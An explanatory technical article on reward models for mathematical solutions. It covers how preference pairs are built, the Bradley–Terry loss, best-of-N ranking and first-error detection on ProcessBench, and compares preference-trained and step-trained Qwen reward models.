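# Reward models trained on preferences between mathematical solutions: ranking by quality and detecting subtle reasoning errors

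## What is a reward model for mathematics, and what two jobs is it given?

A reward model for mathematics is a neural network that takes a problem and a written solution and returns a number. It is trained to give better solutions higher numbers. The solutions come from another network, the solver (also called the "policy" or "generator"), a language model that writes out its working before it states an answer. Solvers choose their words with some randomness, so eight attempts at one problem give eight different solutions. Perhaps three are right, and the wrong ones often read just as smoothly.

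Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) developed the method at OpenAI in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math word problems, and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a solver model. They marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, then trained a second model, which they called a verifier, to predict the mark. At test time the solver wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the one the verifier scored highest became the answer. This improved performance about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size would have.

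Developers now use such scores to train solvers as well as to pick answers. The reward model described in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) selected solutions for the solver's training data, supplied the reward in reinforcement learning (training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely), and ranked samples at test time. If the reward model misses a mistake, the next solver can therefore learn to repeat it.

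Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer, which predicts the next word, with a small layer that outputs a single number. Some designs give one number for the whole solution, and others give one for each step, which in practice is a line or paragraph of the written working.

### Where preference pairs come from

Many reward models learn from preference pairs, which are two solutions to the same problem with one marked as better. The model scores each solution, and the training loss depends on the difference between the two scores and pushes the better solution's score above the other's. The label can come from a person, another model or the final answer, and "better" means something different in each case.

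For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people independently compare each pair of responses on a scale from "much better" to "much worse" and justify their score in a sentence or two. The researchers averaged the three scores that agreed most, discarding the sample if even those lay far apart. For the 4,918 samples on science, technology, engineering and mathematics, annotators needed a degree in a relevant subject. The scale measures overall quality, so clarity and completeness can count alongside correctness.

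Model judgements are easier to collect in bulk. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 103,000 training pairs by having the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 compare reasoning traces, the long working that a solver produces before its final response. They showed it each pair in both orders and kept only the pairs for which it preferred the same trace both times. Every trace reached the correct answer, so the preferences reflect how well organised, efficient and locally sound the reasoning is, not which answer is right.

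The third source, checking final answers against a reference, needs neither a human reader nor an elaborate judge. For the reward model Qwen2.5-Math-RM, Yang and colleagues took 361,000 English and 257,000 Chinese problems with six sampled solutions each. They dropped problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong, then paired each right solution with each wrong one for the same problem, so a problem with two right solutions and four wrong ones yields eight pairs. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to GSM8K and the competition problems of the MATH dataset, producing about 63,000 pairs. Because nobody reads the working, a solution that reaches the correct number by faulty reasoning counts as correct, as Cobbe and colleagues had already noted of their own labels.

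Recent training sets mix the sources. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) builds its training set from four public collections, including HelpSteer3's human preferences and Math-DPO-10K, which pairs a correct step with an erroneous alternative. It then uses a large language model to evaluate every pair and discards those where the model's verdict contradicts the existing label.

### Ranking solutions

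One job of a reward model is to rank solutions to the same problem by quality. The simplest measure of this is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the better solution higher, and guessing gives 50%.

Developers often count the failures instead. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) reports how often reward models scored an incorrect solution above the reference solution. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward did this in 136 of 4,919 evaluations, or 2.76%. For the original version of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the rate on GSM8K was above 12%.

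Such figures depend on which wrong solutions go into the comparison. Wang and colleagues point out that in the mathematics pairs of RewardBench, a popular test of reward models, the preferred solutions put the answer in a LaTeX box, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A model could get those pairs right from the formatting alone.

Best-of-N is closer to actual use than judging pairs. The solver generates N solutions to each test problem, the reward model scores them all, and the experimenter checks the final answer of the top-scoring one. The result is the percentage of problems where that answer is right. This is also harder than judging pairs, because one wrong solution scored above all the right ones is enough to make the pick wrong. Suppose one solution in eight is right and the reward model orders each right–wrong pair correctly 95% of the time. The seven comparisons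 are not quite independent, but if they were, the right solution would rank first only about 70% of the time.

A best-of-N percentage means little without two reference points. The baseline is the accuracy of majority voting, which picks the most common final answer among the N samples without using a reward model. The ceiling is the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions is correct, since no selection method can pick a correct answer that isn't among the samples.

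Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Averaged over seven benchmarks, majority voting scored 66.2%, and the ceiling, the score with perfect selection, was 74.7%. A reward model could therefore improve on majority voting by at most 8.5 points on average, but the possible gain varies widely by benchmark. On GSM8K, majority voting scored 96.7% and the ceiling was 98.1%, a gap of 1.4 points. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, the scores were 44.4% and 59.6%, a gap of 15.2 points.

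Best-of-N evaluation grades only the final answer of the chosen solution, so a reward model gets full credit for picking a solution with an incorrect step if that answer is correct.

### Finding the first error

The other job is first-error identification. The model receives one solution, with no second solution to compare it with, and must locate the earliest wrong step or indicate that there is none.

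Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROCESSBENCH*, give an example that shows what this involves. The problem is to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small solver, wrote a solution that runs as follows, with the paragraphs counted from zero:

- Paragraph 0: cosine repeats every 360°.
- Paragraph 1: 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
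- Paragraph 2: cosine is also symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
- Paragraph 3: cosine is even, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

This reasoning gives n = 28, which is wrong. The error is a missing minus sign in paragraph 2, where the correct identity is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. cos 208° is about −0.88, while cos 28° is about +0.88. The solution should have used cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which gives n = 360 − 208 = 152.

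The error is subtle because a corrected paragraph would have the same length and nearly the same words. The claim that the graph of cosine is symmetric about 180° is true, but the formula attached to it is false because it has 180 where it should have 360. The rest of the solution reads fluently, with no contradiction or change of tone to reveal the mistake.

Paragraph 3 shows why steps after an error are hard to label. Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) does equal cos 28°. An annotator could reasonably mark the step correct because it is valid by itself, or incorrect because it belongs to a derivation that has already gone wrong. Zheng and colleagues avoid this dispute by asking only for the earliest error, which here is in paragraph 2. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, also stopped at the first wrong step when they trained a model on human step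 labels, mainly because this kept the labelling cheap and made the comparison with whole-solution labels more direct.

For ranking, a reward model would only need to score this solution below one that ends with the answer 152, and it could do that without locating the false identity.

### How ProcessBench scores detection

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions of this kind, each labeled with the location of its first error or as error-free. The problems come from the test sets of GSM8K (400 solutions), MATH (1,000), OlympiadBench (1,000) and Omni-MATH, another olympiad-level collection (1,000). Twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions. Some solutions were split into tiny fragments and others into long blocks containing several inferences, so Zheng and colleagues had a language model re-divide every solution into logically complete paragraphs. They removed any solution whose final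 answer changed in the process. For each test set, they selected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

The annotators had doctoral-level mathematical expertise and passed an examination before they began. They were given reference solutions because without these they hesitated over the harder problems. Three annotators judged each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and then a fifth, until three gave the same verdict. The researchers discarded solutions on which no three of the five agreed, about 30% of the total. They also discarded the under 1% of cases in which the final answer was wrong but the annotators found no error.

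The discard rule makes the surviving labels more trustworthy, but it also removes most errors on which experts cannot agree. Disagreement was most common on hard problems, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may have removed some of the most challenging ones. The first three annotators had agreed outright on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained.

Its headline number is an F1 score, which here has a particular meaning. It combines two accuracies:

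- **Accuracy on flawed solutions:** the share for which the model names exactly the right paragraph. Flagging an error in the wrong place earns nothing. Solutions with a correct final answer but a wrong step belong to this group.
- **Accuracy on sound solutions:** the share for which the model reports no error.

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, that is, twice their product divided by their sum. When Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math-RM on the GSM8K part, it scored 41.1 on flawed solutions and 46.1 on sound ones:

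F1 = (2 × 41.1 × 46.1) / (41.1 + 46.1) = 43.5

With two such similar numbers, the ordinary average would be almost the same as the harmonic mean. The choice matters more when the numbers are further apart. A model that never reports an error gets 100 on sound solutions and 0 on flawed ones, so its ordinary average is 50 but its F1 is 0. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct came close to this when Zheng and colleagues prompted it to look for errors in the GSM8K solutions. It passed every sound solution and located 15.5% of the errors, for an F1 of 26.8.

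The benchmark requires the index of a paragraph, but a reward model outputs numbers. For models that score each step on a continuous scale, Zheng and colleagues took the first step scoring below a threshold as the model's choice, using the threshold that gave the best F1 on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-Math-RM normally gives one score per solution, so Zhang, Zheng and colleagues split each solution of N steps into N separate instances and scored them individually. Its score of 43.5 therefore measures performance on a task it was not trained to do.

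### Kinds of reward model, and one ambiguous name

An outcome reward model learns from labels on whole solutions, which usually record whether the final answer matches the reference. A process reward model scores every step. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on human judgements of individual steps, and multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct when they needed one score for ranking.

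A generative reward model, also called a critic or a judge, is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a verdict. Zheng and colleagues obtained an assessment of the cosine solution by prompting QwQ-32B-Preview, a general reasoning model that they had not trained for the task. In its critique, the model tests the suspect identity at 30°, finds that cos 150° and cos 30° have opposite signs, and identifies paragraph 2 as the location of the error.

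These categories overlap. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats the form of the output (a bare score or generated text) separately from the level at which the model gives its reward (whole solutions or steps). The training loss is a further choice. A model that outputs a bare score can learn by comparing two solutions or by classifying individual solutions as right or wrong.

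The name "outcome reward model" is ambiguous because researchers use it for models trained with either loss. Lightman and colleagues' outcome model is a classifier trained to predict whether a single solution's answer was correct. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AceMath*, use the same name for a model trained on comparisons. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues also use it for Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, which Yang and colleagues trained with a ranking loss over right and wrong solutions. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on learning from human feedback, holds that a model trained on such pairs is technically not an outcome reward model.

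Lightman and colleagues' outcome model was trained on coarse labels without a comparison loss, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B was trained with both coarse labels and a comparison loss. If the Qwen model misses errors, that result alone cannot show whether the labels or the loss caused the misses.

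## How does a reward model learn from pairs, and what does the training leave out?

The usual loss for preference pairs is the Bradley–Terry loss. Its name comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a statistical model of paired comparisons in 1952. In their model each item has a hidden strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers item i to item j is i's share of the two strengths:

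P(i preferred to j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the loss from this formula. The first move is to write each strength as the exponential of a score, p = eʳ, so that scores can be negative as well as positive. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the first exponential then leaves an expression that depends only on the difference between the two scores:

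P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

The symbol σ stands for the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability and equals 0.5 at zero. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded preference:

loss = −ln σ(d), where d = r(better) − r(worse)

Suppose a reward model gives the better solution a score of 2.0 and the worse one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the modeled probability that the better solution is preferred is about 0.82, and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70.

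Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss. The slope of the loss is −(1 − σ(d)) with respect to the better solution's score and +(1 − σ(d)) with respect to the worse one's. The quantity 1 − σ(d) is the probability the model assigned to the wrong order. It is 0.18 in the example, 0.82 when the scores are reversed, and 0.007 when the better solution leads by 5 points. A pair that the model already ranks correctly with high confidence therefore barely changes the parameters. Because the two slopes are equal and opposite, each pair pushes the two scores apart without directly moving their average.

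When human judges disagree about two solutions, the loss is lowest at a specific gap between the solutions' scores. If 82% of judges prefer the first solution, for example, that gap is 1.5. When the labels come from final answers, the correct solution always wins, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and the gap's size no longer corresponds to a proportion of judges.

### A score with no fixed zero

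Adding 10 to both scores in the example gives 12.0 and 10.5. The difference is still 1.5, so the probability, the loss and the gradient don't change. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) states that adding any constant C(x), which may depend on the prompt x, to all of a reward model's scores produces an equivalent model. In mathematics the prompt is the problem, so each problem can have its own offset.

The loss does not define a score above which a solution to any problem counts as correct. A model could score right solutions 12 and wrong ones 10 on one problem, and right solutions 1 and wrong ones −1 on another. It would rank every pair correctly, with a gap of 2 each time, but a threshold high enough to reject the wrong solutions to the first problem would also reject the right solutions to the second.

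The offset doesn't affect best-of-N selection, because all N candidates answer the same problem, but it can affect error detection, which judges one solution at a time. When Zheng and colleagues chose a single threshold on GSM8K and applied it to the rest of ProcessBench, they relied on scores meaning roughly the same thing across problems.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that best-of-N selection may return the least bad of many unacceptable responses. They give annotators an "outside option" of rejecting every response shown. Rejection has a fixed score of zero, and a response's score is the log-odds of an annotator choosing it over rejection, so a positive score means "acceptable". In an experiment on the sentiment of film reviews, ordinary best-of-N returned more than twice as many unacceptable responses at N = 32 as at N = 1. Using the new score as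 a filter cut such failures by 70%. The experiment did not cover mathematics, but a reward model trained only on pairs of mathematical solutions also lacks a fixed zero that marks the boundary of acceptability.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a simpler repair, a separate calibration layer that converts scores into probabilities. *Helping or Herding?* uses another, adding a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum in each pair, which draws scores of 12.0 and 10.5 towards 0.75 and −0.75. The penalty was meant to make several reward models' scores comparable before combining them. It would also put zero somewhere between the right and wrong solutions in a right–wrong pair, but if both solutions were wrong, zero would fall between two wrong solutions.

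Even without a repair, a trained network may learn an approximate zero point shared across problems. The same parameters score every solution to every problem, so the network has no separate constant to adjust for each one. If an answer that contradicts the question lowers the score on thousands of training problems, it will probably lower the score on a new problem too. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) says this kind of transfer requires the reward function to change smoothly between similar prompts, and notes that the function may not be smooth enough for scores to carry over.

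The available measurements suggest that reward models trained on pairs judge correctness better than chance but not reliably. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tests Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which learned from 26 million preference pairs, on judging whether answers are correct. Every method in the comparison received the same calibration labels. On PPE, a benchmark that includes mathematics, the Skywork model reached an AUROC of 0.708. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. A model built to give a probability of correctness reached 0.809. The two models are different networks, so the difference in loss may not explain the whole gap. On preference benchmarks that matched its training format, the Skywork model did better.

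*Poolwise* (2026) examines the offsets more directly, though on general text. When reward models scored the same response with different wrong prompts, the choice of prompt changed the score about as much as the choice of response did. A reward model's average score for a prompt correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58 on HelpSteer, a set of rated assistant responses, but only 0.08 to 0.24 on Reddit posts.

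*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) compares reward models' confidence with their accuracy in several subject areas. It suggests that confidence is a weaker guide to accuracy in mathematics because a small error can make a solution fail completely. This is a proposed explanation for a pattern in the results, and the experiment did not isolate the effect of such errors.

### The recipes for Qwen2.5-Math-RM and AceMath-RM

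Two reward models for mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B and AceMath-72B-RM, show how developers apply the loss in practice. Both learn from groups of six solutions to a problem, k of them right and 6 − k wrong by final answer, and both use a "listwise" form of the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −[1 / (k(6 − k))] × the sum of ln σ(r(right) − r(wrong)) over all right–wrong pairs

The model scores each of the six solutions once and then forms every pair from those scores. Three right and three wrong solutions make nine pairs, so processing each pair separately would mean processing 18 solutions instead of six. Liu and colleagues found that training AceMath's 7-billion-parameter model on separate pairs gave about the same accuracy but took 3.7 times as long. Dividing the loss for each problem by its number of pairs keeps a problem with nine pairs from counting for more than a problem with five.

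Yang and colleagues built their reward model from a version of their solver that had already learned from worked solutions, and added two linear layers to produce the score. They added solutions from intermediate versions of the solver and from models of other sizes to the data so that the comparisons would not all be very easy.

Their stated aim was to supply "more granular feedback" on the quality of reasoning and intermediate steps, but the labels contain no information about individual steps. The model can therefore become sensitive to false steps only as a by-product of learning which solutions reach the right answer.

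For AceMath, Liu and colleagues used a single linear layer to compute the score from the network's internal representation of the solution's last token (a word or fragment of a word). By then the network has processed the whole solution, but a false identity detected halfway through affects the score only if the last token's representation contains information about it.

The training data came from fourteen language models, which each wrote four solutions to a problem, giving 56 candidates. A program then marked a solution as correct if its final answer matched a reference answer from GPT-4o-mini, which could itself be wrong. The program could also fail to recognise that two forms of an answer, such as 1/2 and 0.5, were equal, and so mark a correct solution as wrong.

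To reduce this second kind of mistake, the researchers used score-sorted sampling. They scored the candidates with Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, then drew correct solutions at random from the 14 highest-scoring correct ones and incorrect solutions from the 14 lowest-scoring incorrect ones. A correct solution with an unusually formatted answer would probably score well, so this rule would tend to keep it out of the group labeled incorrect. The rule raised AceMath-7B-RM's average best-of-8 score across seven benchmarks only slightly, from 67.07% with random sampling to 67.41%.

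The rule may weaken error detection in a way this test would not reveal. A wrong solution with one well-hidden mistake may also get a high score from the Qwen model. Where a problem has more than 14 wrong candidates, score-sorted sampling removes the highest-scoring ones, whether they are correct solutions mislabelled as wrong or persuasive solutions with a real error. With 28 right and 28 wrong candidates, half of each group is excluded from sampling. AceMath then learns mostly from wrong solutions that an earlier reward model could already recognise. Liu and colleagues did not measure this effect, and it would be weaker on problems with few wrong candidates.

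The researchers also tried to stop the reward model from depending on style. Solvers write much shorter solutions when their prompt contains short examples, so the researchers used such prompts to generate brief solutions to 2,000 multiple-choice problems. For another 30,000 problems, they collected solutions from AceMath's own solvers, whose work the reward model would have to judge. The finished set had 356,000 problems with six solutions each.

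The researchers dropped problems that had no right–wrong pair, as Yang and colleagues had done. These problems could show a model what a group of all good or all bad solutions looks like. Rho and Lee's annotators would have chosen the outside option for many of the all-wrong groups.

### Six solutions and eight pairs

A small invented case shows what these groups teach. A rectangle has a perimeter of 20 and a length of 6, and the problem asks for its area. The width is (20 − 12) / 2 = 4, so the area is 24. A solver produces six solutions:

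- **A, B and C** follow this correct reasoning in slightly different words and answer 24.
- **D** forgets that a rectangle has two widths and gets 20 − 12 = 8. It then uses the formula for a triangle, ½ × 6 × 8, and answers 24.
- **E** makes the same mistake about the width but uses the correct area formula, 6 × 8, and answers 48.
- **F** finds the correct width, adds the sides instead of multiplying them, and answers 10.

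Four solutions have the right final answer and two don't, which gives eight pairs: A–E, A–F, B–E, B–F, C–E, C–F, D–E and D–F. D is in two pairs and is the preferred solution in both. It is never compared with A, B or C, because the loss only compares solutions that have the right answer with solutions that don't.

The pair D–E is the more damaging of the two. Both solutions contain the same false width and differ only in the second step, where D uses the wrong formula and E uses the correct one. The training signal favours D, which has two errors, over E, which has one.

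The gradient treats D exactly like a sound solution. If all six scores start equal, each pair has a prediction error of 0.5 and a weight of one eighth. A, B, C and D each appear in two pairs, so each gets an upward push of 2 × 0.5 / 8 = 0.125. E and F each appear in four pairs and get a downward push of 0.25.

Suppose that training on other problems has already led the model to give reasoning like D's a lower score. It gives A, B and C a score of 3, D a score of 1, and E and F a score of 0. A leads each wrong solution by 3, which leaves a prediction error of 0.047, while D leads by only 1, which leaves an error of 0.269. The upward push on D is then about 0.067, nearly six times the push of 0.012 on A, so training treats D's lower score as an error even though it is justified.

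The model can score D below A with little increase in the loss, provided D stays well above E and F, but none of the eight pairs trains it to do so. A pair with A marked as better than D would, but someone or something has to read the working to produce that label. Zhang, Li and colleagues, for example, collected preferences between traces with correct answers.

The outcome labels are at fault here. A classifier trained on the same labels would also learn that D is right, whereas a model trained with a comparison loss on better labels would not. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for the second point in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model that wrongly accepted 69.3% of the bad steps in PRMBench, a test of step-level judgement. They then applied the Bradley–Terry loss to pairs of steps, one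 correct and one incorrect, that continue the same partial solution.

That rate fell to 61.1% with the comparison loss and 12,000 pairs, but only to 67.0% with the usual step-by-step classification loss and 132,000 examples. The full method, which added extra pairs and an easy-to-hard training order to the comparison loss, brought it down to 47.1%. It also wrongly rejected 12.7% of good steps, up from 4.3%, so part of the improvement came from the model being stricter. However, the researchers reported a better trade-off between the two kinds of error across a range of thresholds. The bad steps in the extra pairs were often true statements that appeared too early in the solution, and rejecting those is a different skill from spotting a false equation. Still, the result shows that a comparison loss can improve the judgement of individual steps.

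### Why near-identical pairs teach little

The comparison loss does have a weakness of its own when two solutions look almost alike to the network. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, traced it to the gradient. In a standard reward model, the score is r = w · h + b. Here h is the list of numbers with which the network represents the problem and solution, w is the set of weights in the final layer, and b is a constant. For one pair, the size of the gradient on w is

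(1 − σ(d)) × ‖h(better) − h(worse)‖

The first factor is the prediction error, and the second is the distance between the two representations. This distance doesn't depend on whether the model ranked the pair correctly. For example, the model might misrank two pairs equally badly, with a prediction error of 0.8 on each. If the representations are 10 units apart in one pair and 0.5 in the other, the updates to w have sizes 8 and 0.4, so the first pair has twenty times the effect of the second.

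This formula is exact for the final layer. For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues derive only an upper limit, assuming that the network changes smoothly from one representation to a nearby one. This limit rules out a large update from a close pair but does not prove that a distant pair produces one. In their measurements, however, the gradient grew steadily with distance among pairs with nearly equal prediction errors. Among the RewardBench categories, pairs in Reasoning had the smallest distances and gradients.

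This matters for subtle errors because a solution and its corrected version can differ by a few symbols. The cosine solution from ProcessBench, for example, has 180 where it should have 360. Pairing that solution with a corrected copy would isolate the mistake, but the model would probably represent the two similarly, making the training update weak. Six independently sampled solutions seldom contain such a pair. Developers can create many such pairs by inserting errors into correct solutions, but the weak updates would reduce the benefit.

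Xie and colleagues' correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by a weight:

weight = average distance / this pair's distance

The training program updates a running average after every batch. If the average is 5, the close pair in the example gets a weight of 10 and the distant pair gets 0.5, so both updates have size 4. The program treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the network can't lower its loss just by moving representations apart.

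The researchers trained two small models on two general collections of 80,000 preference pairs. They tuned the learning rate for the ordinary Bradley–Terry models and compared their best results with NormBT on RewardBench:

| Base model | Training pairs | Reasoning accuracy, ordinary loss → NormBT | Average accuracy, ordinary loss → NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it | Unified-Feedback | 75.41% → 80.71% | 72.25% → 73.57% |
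| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Unified-Feedback | 71.70% → 76.93% | 75.24% → 76.96% |
| gemma-2b-it | Skywork-Reward-Preference | 77.46% → 80.71% | 78.63% → 80.12% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Skywork-Reward-Preference | 67.05% → 74.60% | 80.31% → 81.48% |

Reasoning accuracy rose by 3.3 to 7.6 points and the overall average by 1.2 to 1.7. For the first model in the table, Xie and colleagues also examined the pairs that the ordinary and corrected versions ranked differently. NormBT's advantage was greatest among the closest pairs, as their explanation predicts.

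Simpler changes recovered part of the gain. Capping the size of the gradient raised the first model's Reasoning accuracy from 75.41% to 77.96%, about half of NormBT's improvement. Without the running average, accuracy fell to 65.04%.

The Reasoning category is also a poor test of whether a model can detect subtle mathematical errors. It mixes programming tasks with mathematics, and Liu and colleagues note that each mathematics pair sets a human-written solution against an incorrect one by GPT-4. The two solutions differ in length and style as well as correctness, and also in the formatting that Wang and colleagues identified as a giveaway. The experiment did not test whether models could identify the first error in a solution, and its models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters.

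NormBT could also amplify bad labels. If a checking program marks 0.5 wrong because the reference answer is 1/2, it can create a pair of nearly identical correct solutions with one labeled as worse. The ordinary loss gives this pair little influence because the solutions are so close, but NormBT would give it much more. Xie and colleagues argue for NormBT on well-curated data, where small distances tend to reflect meaningful differences.

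### Classification instead of comparison

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that ranking does not require the Bradley–Terry loss. Choosing the best response depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order, such as doubling every score, leaves the choice the same. They use the term "order consistency" for the requirement that a reward model order responses correctly.

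A plain classifier can learn to rank responses from preference pairs. The developer splits each pair, labels the winner 1 and the loser 0, and trains a model to predict each response's label separately. The model's logit, which a sigmoid would convert to a probability, serves as the score. If the classifier labels both responses in a pair correctly, it must order them correctly, so the chance of misordering them is at most the sum of the chances of mislabeling each one.

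With outcome labels, the classification loss is −ln σ(r) for a correct solution and −ln(1 − σ(r)) for an incorrect one. For the earlier scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the two losses add up to about 1.10. Adding 10 to both scores raises the total to about 10.5, nearly all of it from the incorrect solution. The classifier's scores therefore have a fixed zero point, where the predicted chance that a solution is correct is 50%. The classifier can also learn from problems whose solutions are all correct or all incorrect.

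Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley–Terry models in more than 12,000 training runs, using six solvers and two sets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used existing reward models in place of human annotators, which let them control how often the labels were wrong. They judged each new reward model by the quality of the response it picked from 500. Classifiers generally did better and were less affected by wrong labels, but Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

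In mathematics, the evidence slightly favours comparison over classification. When Liu and colleagues trained AceMath-72B-RM as a classifier, its best-of-8 accuracy fell from 69.53% to 68.66%. They had designed the groups of six for the comparison loss, which may have given it an advantage. If checking final answers produces few labelling mistakes, the result also fits Sun and colleagues' finding about clean labels. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites work in which the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss outperformed other pairwise losses.

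By contrast, *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that, on general assistant responses, regression models, which predict a rating for each response, beat Bradley–Terry models by a large margin. Both kinds were trained on the same underlying responses, but the regression models learned from ratings and the Bradley–Terry models from preferences. The preference data also left out responses that annotators could not tell apart. The advantage may therefore come from the richer labels as much as from the loss. Earlier work with models of about 70 billion parameters had found little difference between regression and Bradley–Terry models.

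All these comparisons measure how well reward models rank or select whole responses. A classifier's fixed zero helps detect errors only if its labels describe the property that matters. With preference labels, a score above zero means that a response would probably win its comparison, and a bad response can win against a worse one. With outcome labels, it means that the final answer is probably right, so Solution D in the rectangle problem would be labeled 1 and should score above zero.

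A comparison loss can also put scores for different problems on a common scale if some pairs contain solutions to different problems. When a right solution to one problem is paired with a wrong solution to another, shifting the scores for just one of the problems changes the loss, so the two problems' offsets are no longer independent. With enough such pairs, only a single constant for the whole data set remains free, and a small set of labelled solutions could determine it. Sun and colleagues found that pairing responses across prompts improved selection, most of all when the responses to each prompt were too similar to teach the model much. They did not test such pairs on mathematics or use them to set a threshold. Under outcome labels, solution D would still be preferred to every wrong solution, whichever problem that solution came from.

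## How large is the gap between ranking and error detection in one model?

The most direct measurement comes from Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team. In January 2025, they tested Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, which was trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions, on both ranking and error detection. They compared it with their new Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model of the same size trained on labels for individual steps.

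| Test | Majority voting | Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (learned from pairs) | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (learned from step labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 accuracy, average of seven benchmarks | 66.2 | 68.9 | 69.3 |
| Best-of-8 accuracy, OlympiadBench | 44.4 | 49.9 | 48.1 |
| ProcessBench F1, average of four parts | – | 38.9 | 78.3 |
| ProcessBench F1, OlympiadBench part | – | 37.6 | 74.3 |

The two models are almost equally good at selecting solutions. Perfect selection would improve on majority voting by 8.5 points, while the preference-trained model improves on it by 2.7 and the step-trained model by 3.1. But the step-trained model's average F1 for finding the first error is twice that of the preference-trained model.

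On OlympiadBench, the preference-trained model picks a correct answer slightly more often than the other model, but its error-detection F1 is about half as high. However, the two tests used different solutions, since a single 7-billion-parameter solver wrote all the candidates for selection.

The near-tie in selection also holds in other settings. When a 72-billion-parameter solver generated the eight candidates, the preference-trained model averaged 70.8 and the step-trained model 70.7. With 64 candidates from the smaller solver and a different set of six benchmarks, the preference-trained model led 60.5 to 59.2. That lead depends on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American competition, where it got 11 right and the step-trained model got 7. On the other five benchmarks, the step-trained model averaged about a point higher.

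Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, a third model in the same tests, has about a tenth as many parameters as Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B and was trained on human labels for individual steps. It averaged 64.9 in best-of-8 selection, which is worse than majority voting, but 56.5 on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B scored 4.0 points higher at selecting solutions but 17.6 points lower at finding errors.

### Missed errors and false alarms

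F1 combines two accuracies, and Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B does poorly on both:

| Part of ProcessBench | Preference-trained model, flawed solutions | Preference-trained model, sound solutions | Step-trained model, flawed solutions | Step-trained model, sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.1 | 46.1 | 78.7 | 97.9 |
| MATH | 39.7 | 58.1 | 74.2 | 88.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.1 | 56.6 | 67.9 | 82.0 |
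| Omni-MATH | 18.8 | 50.2 | 64.8 | 78.8 |

The model reports an error in 42% to 54% of the sound solutions. On Omni-MATH, it identifies the paragraph containing the error in fewer than one in five flawed solutions. The failures can be either missed errors or errors reported in an earlier, correct paragraph, and the published scores do not separate the two.

A sound solution passes this test only if all its paragraphs do, so false alarms add up quickly. Sound GSM8K solutions average 5.1 paragraphs. If the verdicts on paragraphs were independent, a model would have to pass about 86% of paragraphs to pass 46.1% of solutions. To pass 97.9% of solutions, as the step-trained model does, it would have to pass more than 99% of paragraphs.

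The preference-trained model, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, still does better than chance, with an F1 of 43.5 on GSM8K and 27.4 on Omni-MATH. A program that labelled a random 30% of solutions correct and picked a random paragraph as the error in each of the rest would score roughly 18 and 13, given the average solution lengths that Zheng and colleagues report for ProcessBench.

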